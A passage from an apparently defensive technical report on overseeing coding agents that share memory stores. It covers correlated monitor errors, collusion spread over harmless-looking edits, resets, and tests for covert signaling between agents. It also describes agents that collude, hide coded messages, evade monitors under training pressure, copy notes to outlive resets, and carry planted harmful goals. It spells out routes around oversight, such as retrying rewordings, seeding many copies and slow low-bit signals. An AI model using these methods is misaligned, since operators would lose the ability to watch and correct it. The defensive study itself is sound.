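An operator could also have a second reviewer check each alarm and act only if both reviewers flag the write. If the second reviewer has the same error rates as the first and their errors are independent, both wrongly flag a harmless write with probability 0.01 × 0.01, or once in 10,000 writes. That leaves about one false alarm and 8.1 true alarms a day.

Independence does most of the work in that calculation. If each reviewer wrongly flags a harmless write with probability p, and their errors have correlation ρ, the probability that both flag it is

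p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p = 0.01 and ρ = 0.39, this is about 0.4%, or 40 times the independent figure. The table applies the same correlation to missed writes:

| Arrangement | Bad writes flagged, out of 10 | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 9.0 | 100 | 8% |
| Both must flag, independent errors | 8.1 | 1 | 89% |
| Both must flag, correlation 0.21 | 8.3 | 22 | 28% |
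| Both must flag, correlation 0.39 | 8.5 | 40 | 18% |
| Either may flag, independent errors | 9.9 | 199 | 5% |

Requiring both reviewers to agree also adds little work, since the second reads only the 109 flagged writes. If either reviewer can raise an alarm, they catch almost every bad write, but both must read all 10,000 writes, and the false alarms double.

The two correlations come from studies of language models as judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine models that classified 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average of 0.21 among ten judges. A standard formula converts k judges with average correlation ρ into an equivalent number of independent ones:

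k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

It gives about 2.2 for the nine judges and 3.5 for the ten. These models weren't reviewing diffs, and their errors were much more common than 1%, so the table shows only how strongly correlation could affect review.

Choosing better models may not reduce shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors among accurate models and among those from the same developer. Hossain and colleagues found strong dependence among accurate frontier models even when they came from different companies. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and another kind of automated judge tended to fail on the same cases, so adding the second kind helped little.

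A second reviewer is more likely to make different mistakes from the first if it uses different evidence. For example, if the first monitor has read agent 2's note, a program that runs test 14 on code known to be correct is a more useful second reviewer than another model that reads the same note.

### Harmless changes that add up

All of these calculations treat each write as either bad or harmless. But a set of changes can have an effect that no single change has:

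| Agent | Change | Why a reviewer might approve it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 3 | Notes that test 14 took 40 minutes | The test log confirms it |
| Agent 5 | Moves test 14 to a "slow tests" group | The group exists for such tests |
| Agent 1 | Runs the slow group once a week instead of on every change | It saves a lot of computing time |
| Agent 4 | Drops tests without a result in the past two days from the release check | Old results may be misleading |

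After the fourth change, the team can usually release code that fails test 14. The agents may have arranged this, or each may have made a sensible decision without thinking about the others. The individual diffs don't show which happened, and the operator can no longer rely on the test in either case.

Existing review tools often miss problems that develop gradually. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) tested them on code that went through several rounds of comments and revisions, and the tools missed most defects whose evidence built up from one round to the next.

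An obvious remedy is to show the monitor the session history. Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, tested how much this helps on 26 simulated attacks, each spread over about two dozen sessions. One monitor judged each session alone, another read the full history in order, and a third read up to 50 messages that a ranking program had picked as the most informative. All three used Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a harder version, another model had reworded suspicious sessions to look like authorized work. Azarafrooz also ran the monitors on 14 harmless histories that resembled attacks.

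| What the monitor read | Attacks caught, original version | Attacks caught, harder version | False alarms on similar harmless histories |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 9 of 14 |
| Full history | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 7 of 14 |
| Up to 50 selected messages | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 3 of 14 |

In the harder version, the full-history monitor caught five attacks that the session-by-session monitor missed. But it also missed six that the other caught, apparently because a few suspicious sessions no longer stood out among so many ordinary ones. The histories filled only about 5% of the model's input limit on average, so the problem wasn't a lack of space.

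In one of the attacks, several agents tacitly colluded, which is the closest case to unsanctioned coordination through a store. All three monitors missed the harder version of this attack. The experiment covered only 26 attacks and one developer's models, so it can't reliably rank the designs, but it shows that a monitor with the complete history can still miss an attack.

### Ways to use history, and what they cost

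Brown and colleagues' monitor looks for related activity across user accounts. It scores each conversation separately and groups similar ones. If the sum of a group's highest scores is high enough, a second model reads the most suspicious conversations together. With a threshold of 0.5, four changes that each scored 0.2 would pass individually, but their sum of 0.8 would trigger a review.

The researchers tested the monitor on cyberattacks divided among accounts. An ordinary monitor caught these only about a fifth as often as earlier kinds of attack. In a further test, they counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any part of it. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the monitor with history caught 66% of attacks and the ordinary one caught 55%, both with a false alarm rate of about 1.5%.

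The gap narrowed as harmless traffic grew, and in the six-agent example harmless writes outnumber bad ones by 999 to 1. Grouping also depends on the parts of an attack resembling each other. The first two changes to test 14 would probably end up in the same group, but agent 1's schedule change doesn't mention the test.

*Magnet* (2026) describes a method that depends less on similar wording. It keeps a checklist of capabilities for each user, marks which ones each session supplied, and combines the marks. For the store, the checklist could contain the steps needed to disable a test: moving it out of the main group, making that group run less often, and ending the requirement for a recent result. If three agents each supply a different step, their records are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the combined record of (1, 1, 1) shows that every step has been supplied. Each mark takes almost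 no space, but someone has to think of the dangerous combination in advance.

The cost of history depends on how much of it the monitor rereads. Suppose each of the 10,000 diffs is 200 tokens long, and the model costs $1 per million tokens. Both figures are assumptions, chosen to make the comparison easy:

| What the monitor reads for each decision | Tokens a day | Cost a day |
|---|---|---|
| The new diff | 2 million | $2 |
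| The new diff and 50 selected earlier ones | 102 million | $102 |
| The new diff and all the day's earlier ones | 10 billion | $10,000 |

Model providers can often reuse their computation on the unchanged beginning of a text, so rereading a growing log costs less than the figures in the table. Reuse works less well with a ranked selection, because new entries keep changing the order. A monitor can also save money by reading history only when something looks suspicious. Brown and colleagues' design did this and added almost no delay for about 99% of requests. In tests, though, ambiguous examples stayed in memory too long and caused false alarms until Brown and colleagues changed the design.

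The monitor can also compare the whole store once a day with its last approved version, which takes less work. A single diff would show that test 14 used to run on every change and no longer counts toward a release. This catches lasting effects even if the monitor doesn't know which agents contributed to them. It misses a message that one agent writes, another reads and the first deletes before the comparison. To find out whether approved entries still let agents coordinate, an operator has to test how agents behave after reading them.

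### When the reviewed version isn't the one in use

A correct verdict also protects agents only if they use the version that the monitor reviewed. For example, Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, announced a backdoor in xz, a Linux compression package. Part of the backdoor was only in the release tarballs, the archives that the project published for others to build from, so anyone who reviewed the public repository wouldn't have seen that part.

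The repository contained the malicious program, disguised as compressed test files. As Julien Malka explains, it stayed inactive unless someone built xz from the tarball, which differed from the repository in a few places. One was a build script, where extra code unpacked the hidden program and installed it. Reviewers had little reason to question strange-looking compressed files in a project that tests decompression. Freund found the backdoor after noticing that remote logins were using an unusual amount of processing power.

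The six coding agents could have the same problem with their build cache. If a monitor reviews the source code but agents can put compiled files in the cache, one agent can submit harmless source and cache a different program under that source's name. To prevent this, the service can compile the approved source itself and refuse cache entries from agents. This takes extra computation, and agents have to wait for the official build. The service can also refuse binary files that a reviewer can't read, or require a readable script that generates them.

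### Training agents on a monitor's verdicts

A developer with thousands of verdicts may want to use them for training, by penalizing agents whenever the monitor rejects their work. But the agents may learn to pass the monitor's review without changing what they do.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, gives an example from a small training run, separate from Google's production models. The run put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working toward an answer. Over the run, words associated with taking shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. But features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where training had no access to the reasoning,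 the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the pressure caused the change.

Google's result concerns a model's reasoning, which can omit a shortcut that the model still takes. A diff includes every line an agent changes, but the agent could learn to word or divide its changes in ways that the monitor accepts. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that models learned to evade monitors when researchers simply penalized whatever the monitors flagged. Google avoids training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal, according to a passage Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*.

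Similar pressure can arise without training if an agent may revise a rejected edit as often as it likes. Suppose each new wording of a bad edit has an independent 10% chance of getting past the monitor. The chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 65%. If the service sends the edit to a person after the second rejection, the chance of getting past the monitor falls to 19%.

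## Clearing shared stores on a schedule

Monitors miss some bad entries, and these can keep influencing agents for as long as they stay in the store. A scheduled reset returns the whole store to an empty or previously approved state, whether or not anyone has found a problem. Operators have other ways to withdraw entries:

| Measure | What it withdraws | When it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Reset | Everything added since the approved state | At fixed times |
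| Expiry | A single entry | When that entry reaches a set age |
| Rollback | Every change after a chosen version | After someone finds a problem |
| Quarantine | Suspect entries, which stay in storage but out of agents' sight | When a reviewer has doubts |

In the test 14 example, the operator could roll the notes file back to its 10:01 version. This would remove agent 2's advice and agent 3's summary, along with any useful notes written since then. It would not undo agent 5's settings change, which is in the repository. Quarantining the advice at 10:02 would have hidden it from the other agents until someone ran the test.

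*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, describes such measures as ways to withdraw a record's influence, which can remain after the record is deleted. Some stores hide old entries without deleting them. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes one that leaves outdated memories out of normal searches but returns them on explicit request. Keeping them is useful for auditing, but an agent that knows what to ask for can still read them.

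### How long traces last

Ants show why the lifetime of a trace matters. Many species mark their paths with a pheromone, a scent that other ants follow. In a model by Goss and colleagues, an ant at a fork chooses the short branch with probability

(20 + S)² ÷ ((20 + S)² + (20 + L)²)

where S and L are the amounts of pheromone on the short and long branches, and each passing ant adds one unit. If 80 ants have marked the long branch before the short one opens, the next ant has only a 4% chance of taking the short one.

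Goss and colleagues left evaporation out of their model because the pheromone lasts about 30 minutes, longer than their experiment. As *Emergent stigmergy and pheromone-guided decisions in a foraging collective* (2026) points out, ants in the model can therefore stay trapped on the wrong trail forever. With evaporation, they eventually escape. For example, if the pheromone halved every 30 minutes and no ant renewed it, the chance of taking the short branch would rise to 20% after one hour and 39% after two.

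Some decay therefore helps a group do its permitted work. *From Pheromones to Policies* (2025), which models worms searching for food, warns that long-lasting pheromone can keep them from exploring new options. *Ledger-State Stigmergy* (2026) describes a similar problem on blockchains, where agents can keep wasting effort on an expired task that nobody has marked as closed, and recommends giving such entries a deadline. A line in the notes file such as "agent 4 is fixing the parser" could also have a deadline.

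But decay removes a trail only if nobody renews it. Jones and Hauert (2026), in *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, gave groups of three language-model agents a shared text store. A program gradually scrambled the letters and digits in older entries and deleted each entry after about 16 rounds. The agents remembered nothing between rounds. In each round they received a short prompt to explore and play, and could use the store and send messages.

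In ten runs of 100 rounds each, many invented names and phrases stayed in use for 20 rounds or more, and some names lasted almost an entire run. The agents kept reading, summarizing and rewriting the material, and each rewrite started a new entry with a new lifetime. Some groups also stored information in entry names, which the program left intact until it deleted the entry. One run produced 1,690 different names.

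Jones and Hauert did no comparison runs without decay, so they couldn't tell whether decay caused this behavior. Their results do show that expiry by age may not clear an entry's content if agents check the store often enough to copy the entry before it expires. A full reset deletes the original and any copies in that store at the same time.

Without decay, a single entry can remain influential for a long time. Das, Tay and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, gave one agent a prompt that induced a harmful goal it couldn't yet act on. They then tested whether a later agent, with an ordinary prompt and an unrelated task, would find the goal in memory and carry it out. In eight tests, up to 100 unrelated sessions added notes between the first agent's session and the later one's. In five of the eight, the goal was still about as effective after those sessions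 as when it was newly planted. An operator therefore can't count on new notes to weaken the influence of old ones.

### How often to reset

Suppose agents need r hours after each reset to re-establish a channel, and the operator clears the store every T hours. The channel is then down for the first r hours of each interval and works for the rest:

usable fraction = 1 − r/T if r is less than T, and 0 otherwise

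| Time between resets | r = 4 hours | r = 1 hour | r = 2 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 83% | 96% | 99.9% |
| 6 hours | 33% | 83% | 99.4% |
| 4 hours | 0% | 75% | 99.2% |
| 1 hour | 0% | 0% | 97% |

Two minutes is a realistic figure for a simple exchange. In one of the worlds that Abrahamsson and colleagues logged, two GPT-6 Astra agents started with an empty store and had read each other's results about two minutes later. Agents whose task doesn't suggest names for the entries would probably take longer. A channel among many agents also takes longer to build. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), more than 50 agents joined the message board at OpenAI within a few hours of its first message. (METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.)

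The model assumes that every reset is complete, that agents start rebuilding immediately, and that rebuilding always takes the same time. If the time varies, its average can be misleading. Suppose resets happen every six hours, and agents need one hour to rebuild after half of them and seven hours after the other half, for an average of four. The channel is usable for 83% of the time in half the intervals and never in the others, or about 42% of the time overall. With a constant rebuild time of four hours, it would be usable 33% of the time.

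The model also measures how long the channel works rather than how much harm it allows. With r = 4 and T = 6, agents have a working channel for two hours in every six, which is plenty of time to pass on a one-bit warning that nobody is reviewing their work. Resets are more useful against projects that need many hours of exchange, provided agents can't carry partial results from one interval to the next.

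Agents may also get faster with practice, but only if something they have learned survives the reset. Suppose the store resets every six hours and r starts at four hours but falls by a quarter after each reset. The usable fraction rises from 33% to 50%, 63%, 72% and 79% over five intervals. To hold it at 33%, the operator would have to shorten the last interval to 1.9 hours.

### What survives a reset

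An agent that keeps running through a reset may still have the deleted notes in its context (the text it can currently see) and can write them back a minute later.

In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested how strongly earlier content in context affects what an agent does next. They gave agents the record of an unfinished task in which a modified model had proposed a prohibited action, and told them to continue. Across four model setups, agents took the prohibited action in 40–95% of 20 scenarios, compared with a harmful-action rate of 0–5% on normal tasks. They were also more likely to take the action when continuing from these records than when given the harmful request directly. The researchers constructed the records and presented them as the agent's own history, so a note that an agent had only read might influence it less.

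Restarting the agents clears their context but not the shared store. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), a program restarted a coding agent every hour but told it five minutes beforehand to update its memory files, so the next session could pick up where the last one had stopped. If the six coding agents restart at noon and their store resets at midnight, a message can survive the restart in the store and the reset in the agents' context. To remove it, the operator has to stop all six agents, clear the store and only then start new sessions.

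Wu and colleagues' epidemic model gives a way to estimate what restarts achieve. If an affected agent passes content to λ others per hour, each adopts the unsafe plan with probability q, and an agent stays affected for 1/γ hours on average, then each affected agent affects

R₀ = λq/γ

others. Suppose λ is 2, q is 0.3 and agents stay affected for three hours. Then R₀ is 1.8, and the plan can keep spreading. If restarts cut the three hours to one, R₀ is 0.6, and an outbreak that starts with one agent reaches an average of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 agents, including the first. These values are only illustrative, since Wu and colleagues did not measure the rates. A restarted agent can also be affected again if it reads the same message in a store that the operator hasn't cleared.

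Messages can also survive as copies in other stores. Das and colleagues removed the agents' memory tool but let files persist between sessions. The first agent wrote its goal to a file in 74% of sessions. A later agent carried out the goal in 11% of runs, compared with 71% when the memory tool was available. The main obstacle was that the later agent had to find and open the file, whereas its memory had loaded automatically. Gemini 3.1 Pro left a file in all 20 scenarios, but its successors acted on it in only 6. Clearing the main store can therefore make a message much harder to find even when a copy exists elsewhere.

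Information from a deleted entry may remain in the store as a summary, a cached plan or a rule that an agent derived from it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends finding and invalidating everything derived from the entry, deleting cached versions and rebuilding the store from approved material. It also recommends testing deletion separately from task performance, because an agent can complete a task correctly while a deleted fact still influences its answer.

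Backups are easy to overlook. If the store crashes an hour after a reset and the operator restores yesterday's backup, the old messages return. Agents can make backups too, as they did on a public wiki. Business Today's *Thousands of OpenAI agents made 15,000 edits on German programming wiki* reports that a moderator there deleted about 100 pages a day while agents created about 400.

A reset also doesn't change what a model learned in training. OpenAI found that training had sometimes reinforced the use of improvised channels. Its agents had a new message board on July 8, three days after OpenAI took the old store offline and one day after cyber evaluations resumed. Agents that learned to improvise channels can start rebuilding without any leftover message, which lowers r in every later interval.

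### The cost of lost memory

Resets also delete notes that agents need for their work. If agents spend w hours after each reset rediscovering what they knew, they lose w/T of their working time, while the channel is closed for r/T of the time. With w = 0.5, r = 4 and T = 6, agents lose about 8% of their working time and the channel is closed 67% of the time. Resetting twice as often doubles the share of working time lost, so changing the schedule can't fix a bad ratio of r to w. If agents can rebuild the channel as quickly as they can recover their notes, they lose an hour of work for each hour the channel is closed.

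Few researchers have measured w for real projects. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* suggests that saving a record of which parts of a repository an agent has explored may reduce repeated discovery, but gives no figure. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) reports that a hard reset reduced behavioral drift by 33%, while the best combination of methods reduced it by 47%. Earlier versions also included figures on how useful the agents remained, but the current version withdraws them because they can't be reproduced from the released data. The drift figures are uncertain too, because each method had only nine trials.

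In experiments by Park and colleagues, teams with a shared directory cleared games more than three times as often as independent agents. Resets frequent enough to stop agents from using one another's findings would probably remove most of that advantage. Sharing also took time to improve results, so with frequent resets agents may put effort into coordinating and lose the notes before they benefit.

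Restarting agents without clearing their files seems to do much less harm than clearing the files too, and can even help. In *Is this machine playing?*, agents that ran for several hours became less active and often fell into idle loops, and hourly restarts helped keep them working. Restarts alone may suit an operator who mainly wants to correct agents that have gone off course, but they leave the shared store open as a channel between agents.

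### Preserving a copy for investigators

A reset can also destroy the evidence of what agents did. METR's investigators estimated that they had captured a little over 90% of the agents' activity on OpenAI's message board. Most transcripts were missing small parts, partly because the agents' containers had been reset. The investigators could still trace much of what happened because they had a copy of 1.2 million entries from the cache. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, from collusion.wiki, describes how researchers used the edit history to rebuild deleted pages on the public wiki. They couldn't recover a few pages because the sites kept only edits above a certain length.

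The operator should save a copy before every reset, even one that seems routine, because the store may contain a channel that nobody has found yet. OpenAI preserved the storage when it took its compromised package store offline on July 5. The copy should include file names, timestamps, failed requests and the log of who read what, since any of these may have carried a message.

The order of the steps also matters. The operator first blocks all access so that agents can't change entries during copying, then saves the copy and records its fingerprint somewhere else, and only then clears the store. Agents must not be able to read the copy, or messages can survive in it as they do in other backups.

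Copies saved at regular resets also protect evidence from later tampering. METR's copy of the cache dated from July 20, after agents had gained administrator access to a system that ran it. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the entries but couldn't rule it out. Earlier copies would have given them something to compare the July 20 copy with.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that some organizations can't lawfully or safely keep complete records, and suggests removing sensitive fields and keeping the rest for a shorter time. An operator who deletes copies after 30 days has that long to discover a problem.

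### Keeping only reviewed entries

An operator can reduce the cost of lost memory by reviewing the store at each reset and keeping the entries that pass. But if a single message survives, agents may not need to rebuild the channel at all. Suppose the store contains m messages, any of which would be enough to restore the channel immediately, and the review catches each one independently with probability c. It catches all of them with probability cᵐ, so the usable fraction becomes

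1 − cᵐ × r/T

For r = 4 hours and resets every six hours:

| Messages in the store | Review catches 90% | Review catches 99% | Full reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 34% | 33% |
| 10 | 77% | 40% | 33% |
| 50 | over 99% | 60% | 33% |

A review that catches 90% of messages is almost as good as a full reset when there is one message, but nearly useless when there are 50, because some will probably get through. Agents could exploit this by leaving many copies of a message. A simple program can easily find identical copies, though, so the calculation applies best to messages with different wording.

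Das and colleagues' results suggest that 90% is optimistic for review of text alone. They had Claude Opus 4.8 read each note before it entered memory and reject any that seemed malicious. In the comparison where removing the memory tool reduced the spread of harmful goals from 71% of runs to 11%, this review reduced it only to 34%. The review worked less well on goals that were harmful only in context, because agents could present them as ordinary policies or lessons from experience. Across all the scenarios, it reduced the rate from 68% to 40% for these goals and from 48% to 14% for plainly harmful ones.

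*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) likewise finds that some harmful entries are similar in meaning to legitimate ones, and suggests quarantining entries from untrusted sources. Quarantine helps little when the writer is an authorized agent. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) points out that bad entries can also be hard to separate from useful ones. Deleting every suspect entry may therefore remove knowledge the agents need.

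A full reset has a similar drawback, since it also deletes warnings. In one of Das and colleagues' long tests, an agent in the eleventh session recognized the planted goal as malicious and added a note telling later agents not to follow it. The goal then stopped working. If a reset had deleted both the goal and the warning but missed a copy of the goal in another file, later agents would have encountered that copy without the warning.

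A stricter review keeps only what a person or program can confirm and deletes the rest. For the six coding agents, the service could rebuild the build cache from approved source code and rerun the tests to produce a new status list. A person could approve the few explanations worth keeping. This takes computation and staff time at every reset, but it would remove a false claim that all tests pass. The operator can't throw away the program every six hours, so the repository would remain, along with any message hidden in working code.

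## Testing whether shared state still affects other agents

Some entries stay in the store whatever defenses an operator uses, and reading them doesn't show whether they still influence other agents. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that retrieves five stored memories while booking a flight. The agent sends the user's credentials to an attacker's payment address contained in a routine-looking memory, while another memory that looks suspicious has no effect.

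Agents' public messages sometimes contain little evidence of collusion. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, simulated committees in which some agents had secret instructions to push for the worse of two options. In 57% of attempts, none of these agents argued for that option in public before the vote. The best detector the researchers could build using only public positions caught 5% of attempts with false alarms limited to 1%. *Who Else Is In?* (2026) reports that agents found partners through hints in ordinary public discussion, and that many of these exchanges escaped monitors that could read the full conversation.

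### Signaling and listening

*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes positive signaling from positive listening. Positive signaling means that an agent's messages are statistically related to what it observes or does. Positive listening means that a message changes what its receiver does. If agent 2 accurately logs its progress in the notes file but no other agent acts differently after reading it, there is positive signaling without positive listening.

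Lowe and colleagues found this combination in pairs of small neural networks that exchanged messages before playing simple games. In games with two possible actions, an agent's message helped predict its own next action, scoring 0.20 on a measure where zero means no relationship. The researchers then trained other pairs but replaced every message with a random one before delivery. The score was still 0.20, although the original messages could not have had any effect. In the pairs that received real messages, changing the message made almost no difference to the other agent's action in 89% of cases. The relationship arose because each agent used the same internal layers to choose its action and its message. When the researchers used a separate network for each choice, the score fell to 0.03.

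Language models can also exchange many messages to little effect, so counting messages doesn't show whether communication helps. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), teams of more capable models wrote more to each other, but the extra communication didn't improve their results. Most messages were status reports to a lead agent that already received each worker's outcome. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), by contrast, coordination fell more when agents lost communication than when they lost memory or reasoning.

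### Changing an entry and rerunning the reader

An operator can test whether an entry affects the agent that reads it with the same kind of rerun that the investigator used for the line about test 14. The operator saves the reader's state, including its context, files and tools, just before it reads the entry, then reruns it several times with the original entry and several times with a changed one. If nothing else differs, a consistent difference in the reader's actions comes from the entry. The reruns should happen in a sandbox so that harmful actions have no real consequences.

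Different changes answer different questions:

| Change to the entry | What a change in the reader's actions suggests |
|---|---|
| Remove it | The entry matters in some way |
| Replace it with another plausible entry | Its particular content matters |
| Reword it | Its wording matters |
| Reverse its conclusion | The reader relies on what it claims |

A test that only removes shared state can be misleading. Lowe and colleagues warn that a neural network may fail when its messages are suddenly blanked, even if they never contained anything useful. A language model might likewise lose time looking for a missing note that another file mentions. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) therefore separates the effect of receiving any message from the effect of its specific content.

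*When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) compares the answers a receiving agent gives when it sees no message, the original message, and a message that reaches the opposite conclusion. When the receiver would have been right on its own, an incorrect message changed its answer in up to 32% of cases. In 94% of the harmful cases the researchers audited, the receiver copied the sender's specific wrong answer.

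Now suppose agent 2 writes, "Parser cleanup done, lexer next." The operator suspects that the wording secretly tells agent 5 that nobody is reviewing commits today. Agent 5 can run either every test or a quick selection before it commits its code, and the operator reruns it 20 times with each version:

| Version of agent 2's note | Runs in which agent 5 ran every test |
|---|---|
| Original | 6 of 20 |
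| Original, repeated | 7 of 20 |
| Reworded: "I've tidied the parser and am moving on to the lexer." | 17 of 20 |
| Replaced with an ordinary note about documentation | 16 of 20 |
| Removed | 17 of 20 |

With only two possible actions, the size of the effect is the difference between the shares. Rewording the note raises the share of full test runs from 0.30 (6 of 20) to 0.85 (17 of 20), a difference of 0.55. The two sets of runs with the original note differ by 0.05, which gives an idea of how much agent 5 varies by chance, and subtracting this leaves 0.50. If the note had no effect, a difference as large as 0.55 would occur only about once in a thousand comparisons.

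Rewording the note has the same effect as removing it, so agent 5 seems to react to its wording rather than its stated meaning. If agent 5 had run every test in 6 of 20 runs with the reworded note and in 17 of 20 with no note, the stated meaning would be the more likely cause.

Testing one entry at a time misses signals stored in more than one place. If agent 2 also put the signal in a file name, agent 5 would receive it even after the operator removed the note, and the test would show no effect. Changing the whole store at once, as Abrahamsson and colleagues did by giving each agent a private namespace, avoids this problem but doesn't identify the entry responsible.

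### The steganographic gap

Agents also react to notes that the operator wants them to use. To find information that only some readers can decode, Anwar and colleagues compare the receiver with an outsider of similar ability that doesn't know any code. They choose a task and measure how much the message improves each one's score:

benefit = best score with the message − best score without it

steganographic gap = receiver's benefit − outsider's benefit

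Dividing the gap by the receiver's benefit gives a normalized gap, which is the share of the benefit that the outsider can't obtain.

For agent 2's note, the task could be to guess whether anyone is reviewing commits today. Suppose agent 5 and the outsider are each right 50% of the time without the note. With it, agent 5 is right 90% of the time and the outsider 60%. The benefit is 40 percentage points for agent 5 and 10 for the outsider. The gap is therefore 30 points, and the normalized gap is 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75.

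Anwar and colleagues first checked that their measure, the normalized gap, rises when they hide more text. They gave a receiver its own written reasoning in plain text and gave an identical outsider a version with some words in Rot13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places in the alphabet. The gap rose from 0 to 1 as the share of enciphered words rose from none to all.

They then used the models they had trained to track coin flips with code words. A receiver that knew all four words gained 52 percentage points of accuracy from the reasoning. An outsider that knew only two gained 37 points, so the normalized gap was 1 − 37/52 ≈ 0.29. The gap was 0.92 for an outsider that knew none of the words. When another outsider had more time to think about a two-word code, it worked out the meanings more often and the gap shrank.

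In a more realistic test, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in a cipher while planting a backdoor in a program. The task was to find the secret input that activates the backdoor. For every outsider they used, the gap grew as they raised the number of training examples from 2,000 to 6,000.

The result depends on the task. Rot13 leaves digits unchanged, so enciphered reasoning about math problems still helped an outsider find the answers, and the gap was near zero. The gap was much larger for the same kind of text when the task was to spot remarks about being under evaluation. An operator who tests only whether agent 2's note helps agents fix the parser could miss a signal about reviews. Anwar and colleagues suggest using a set of tasks based on specific threats.

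In all these experiments, the same model acted as writer and receiver, so they don't show how well the measure works between separate agents. A receiver that knows about the test could also do badly on purpose to hide how much the shared state helps it. A positive gap shows only that the receiver can use hidden information when asked, not that it does so in its own work.

### Partner-outsider positive listening

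Denamganaï (2026), in *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, measures what agents actually do, so the operator doesn't have to choose a separate task. The method, PoPLi for short, compares how much the suspected partner and an outsider change their actions when someone rewords a message without changing its meaning:

PoPLi = partner's change − outsider's change

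Each change ranges from 0 to 1 before chance variation is subtracted, as in the example with agent 5. The outsider is a fresh copy of the partner's model that has the partner's role and public history but not its private instructions or notes. If the outsider ran each test as often with one wording of agent 2's note as with the other, its change would be zero and PoPLi would be 0.50.

Denamganaï tested this in a simulated market with three sellers and three buyers. In the secret code, a message starting with S meant that one seller should keep its price, and a message starting with L meant that it should lower it. A script wrote the coded messages, so the first letter had no connection with the message's meaning. The table shows averages over 40 messages from ten markets of each kind, and whether Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that there was collusion after reading every seller's messages. The last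 two rows come from the same ten markets.

| Market | PoPLi (95% interval) | Markets the text monitor flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.02 (−0.09 to 0.04) | 9 of 10 |
| Shared reward, neutral messages | −0.01 (−0.13 to 0.10) | 10 of 10 |
| Shared reward, openly stated intention | −0.10 (−0.22 to 0.00) | 10 of 10 |
| Shared reward and secret code | 0.59 (0.41 to 0.75) | 6 of 10 |
| Secret code, words agree with it | 0.48 (0.32 to 0.64) | 9 of 10 |
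| Secret code, words contradict it | 0.53 (0.30 to 0.74) | 9 of 10 |

PoPLi clearly separated the markets with a code from those without one, but the text monitor didn't. The monitor's alarms in markets without collusion had some basis, because sellers there talked openly about minimum prices. When the monitor read only the messages of the seller that sent the code, it flagged none of the 50 markets.

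These averages don't give an error rate for a single message or pair of agents. The code was also close to ideal for the test, because rewording almost always changes the first letter. PoPLi can't detect a code based on which true statement a writer chooses to make, because paraphrasing preserves that choice. It also changes only the latest message, so it can miss a signal in earlier ones. Denamganaï used one model and one market, and assumed that the agents weren't trying to evade the test. Agents that expected someone to alter their messages could add a secret mark and ignore messages without it.

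### Black-box steganalysis

PoPLi requires rerunning the agents. An operator can't rerun another company's agents because it has no access to their models and private prompts. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a black-box detector for this situation, which uses only the agents' visible behavior. Steganalysis means looking for signs of a hidden message without having to decode it.

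The detector combines five kinds of evidence:

- whether agents' outputs are statistically related to an outcome, such as who wins an auction, across repeated runs
- whether the pattern disappears when the analyst shuffles the agents' identities
- whether their wording differs from ordinary text in the same setting
- whether their messages and actions have unusual timing
- whether their sequences of tool calls are unusual

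A trained model turns these into one score. The operator scores episodes known to be innocent and sets the alarm threshold above 99% of their scores, for a false alarm rate of about 1%. The design calls for testing against an opponent that keeps changing its code to lower the score.

The detector has no measured error rates. Ghanem labels all the figures in the paper's results tables, including the near-perfect detection of known codes, as illustrative placeholders that must be replaced with results from real runs.

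The paper does derive a limit for any detector of this kind. If α is the false alarm rate and ε is the relative entropy between innocent and colluding behavior, a measure of how much their statistics differ, then

detection rate ≤ α + √(ε/2)

With α = 0.01 and ε = 0.005, no detector can catch more than 6% of collusion. If the detector sees only half of the colluding agents' messages, the limit falls to about 4.5%. Agents can reduce ε by sending less information per round, so agents that need only a few bits and can send them slowly are the hardest to catch. Ghanem also expects agents to evade detection by spreading a message across sessions.

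The limit assumes the detector only observes the agents. Ghanem suggests that one that interferes with them might do better. One way to interfere is to change a note and then rerun the agent that read it.

### Hard cases

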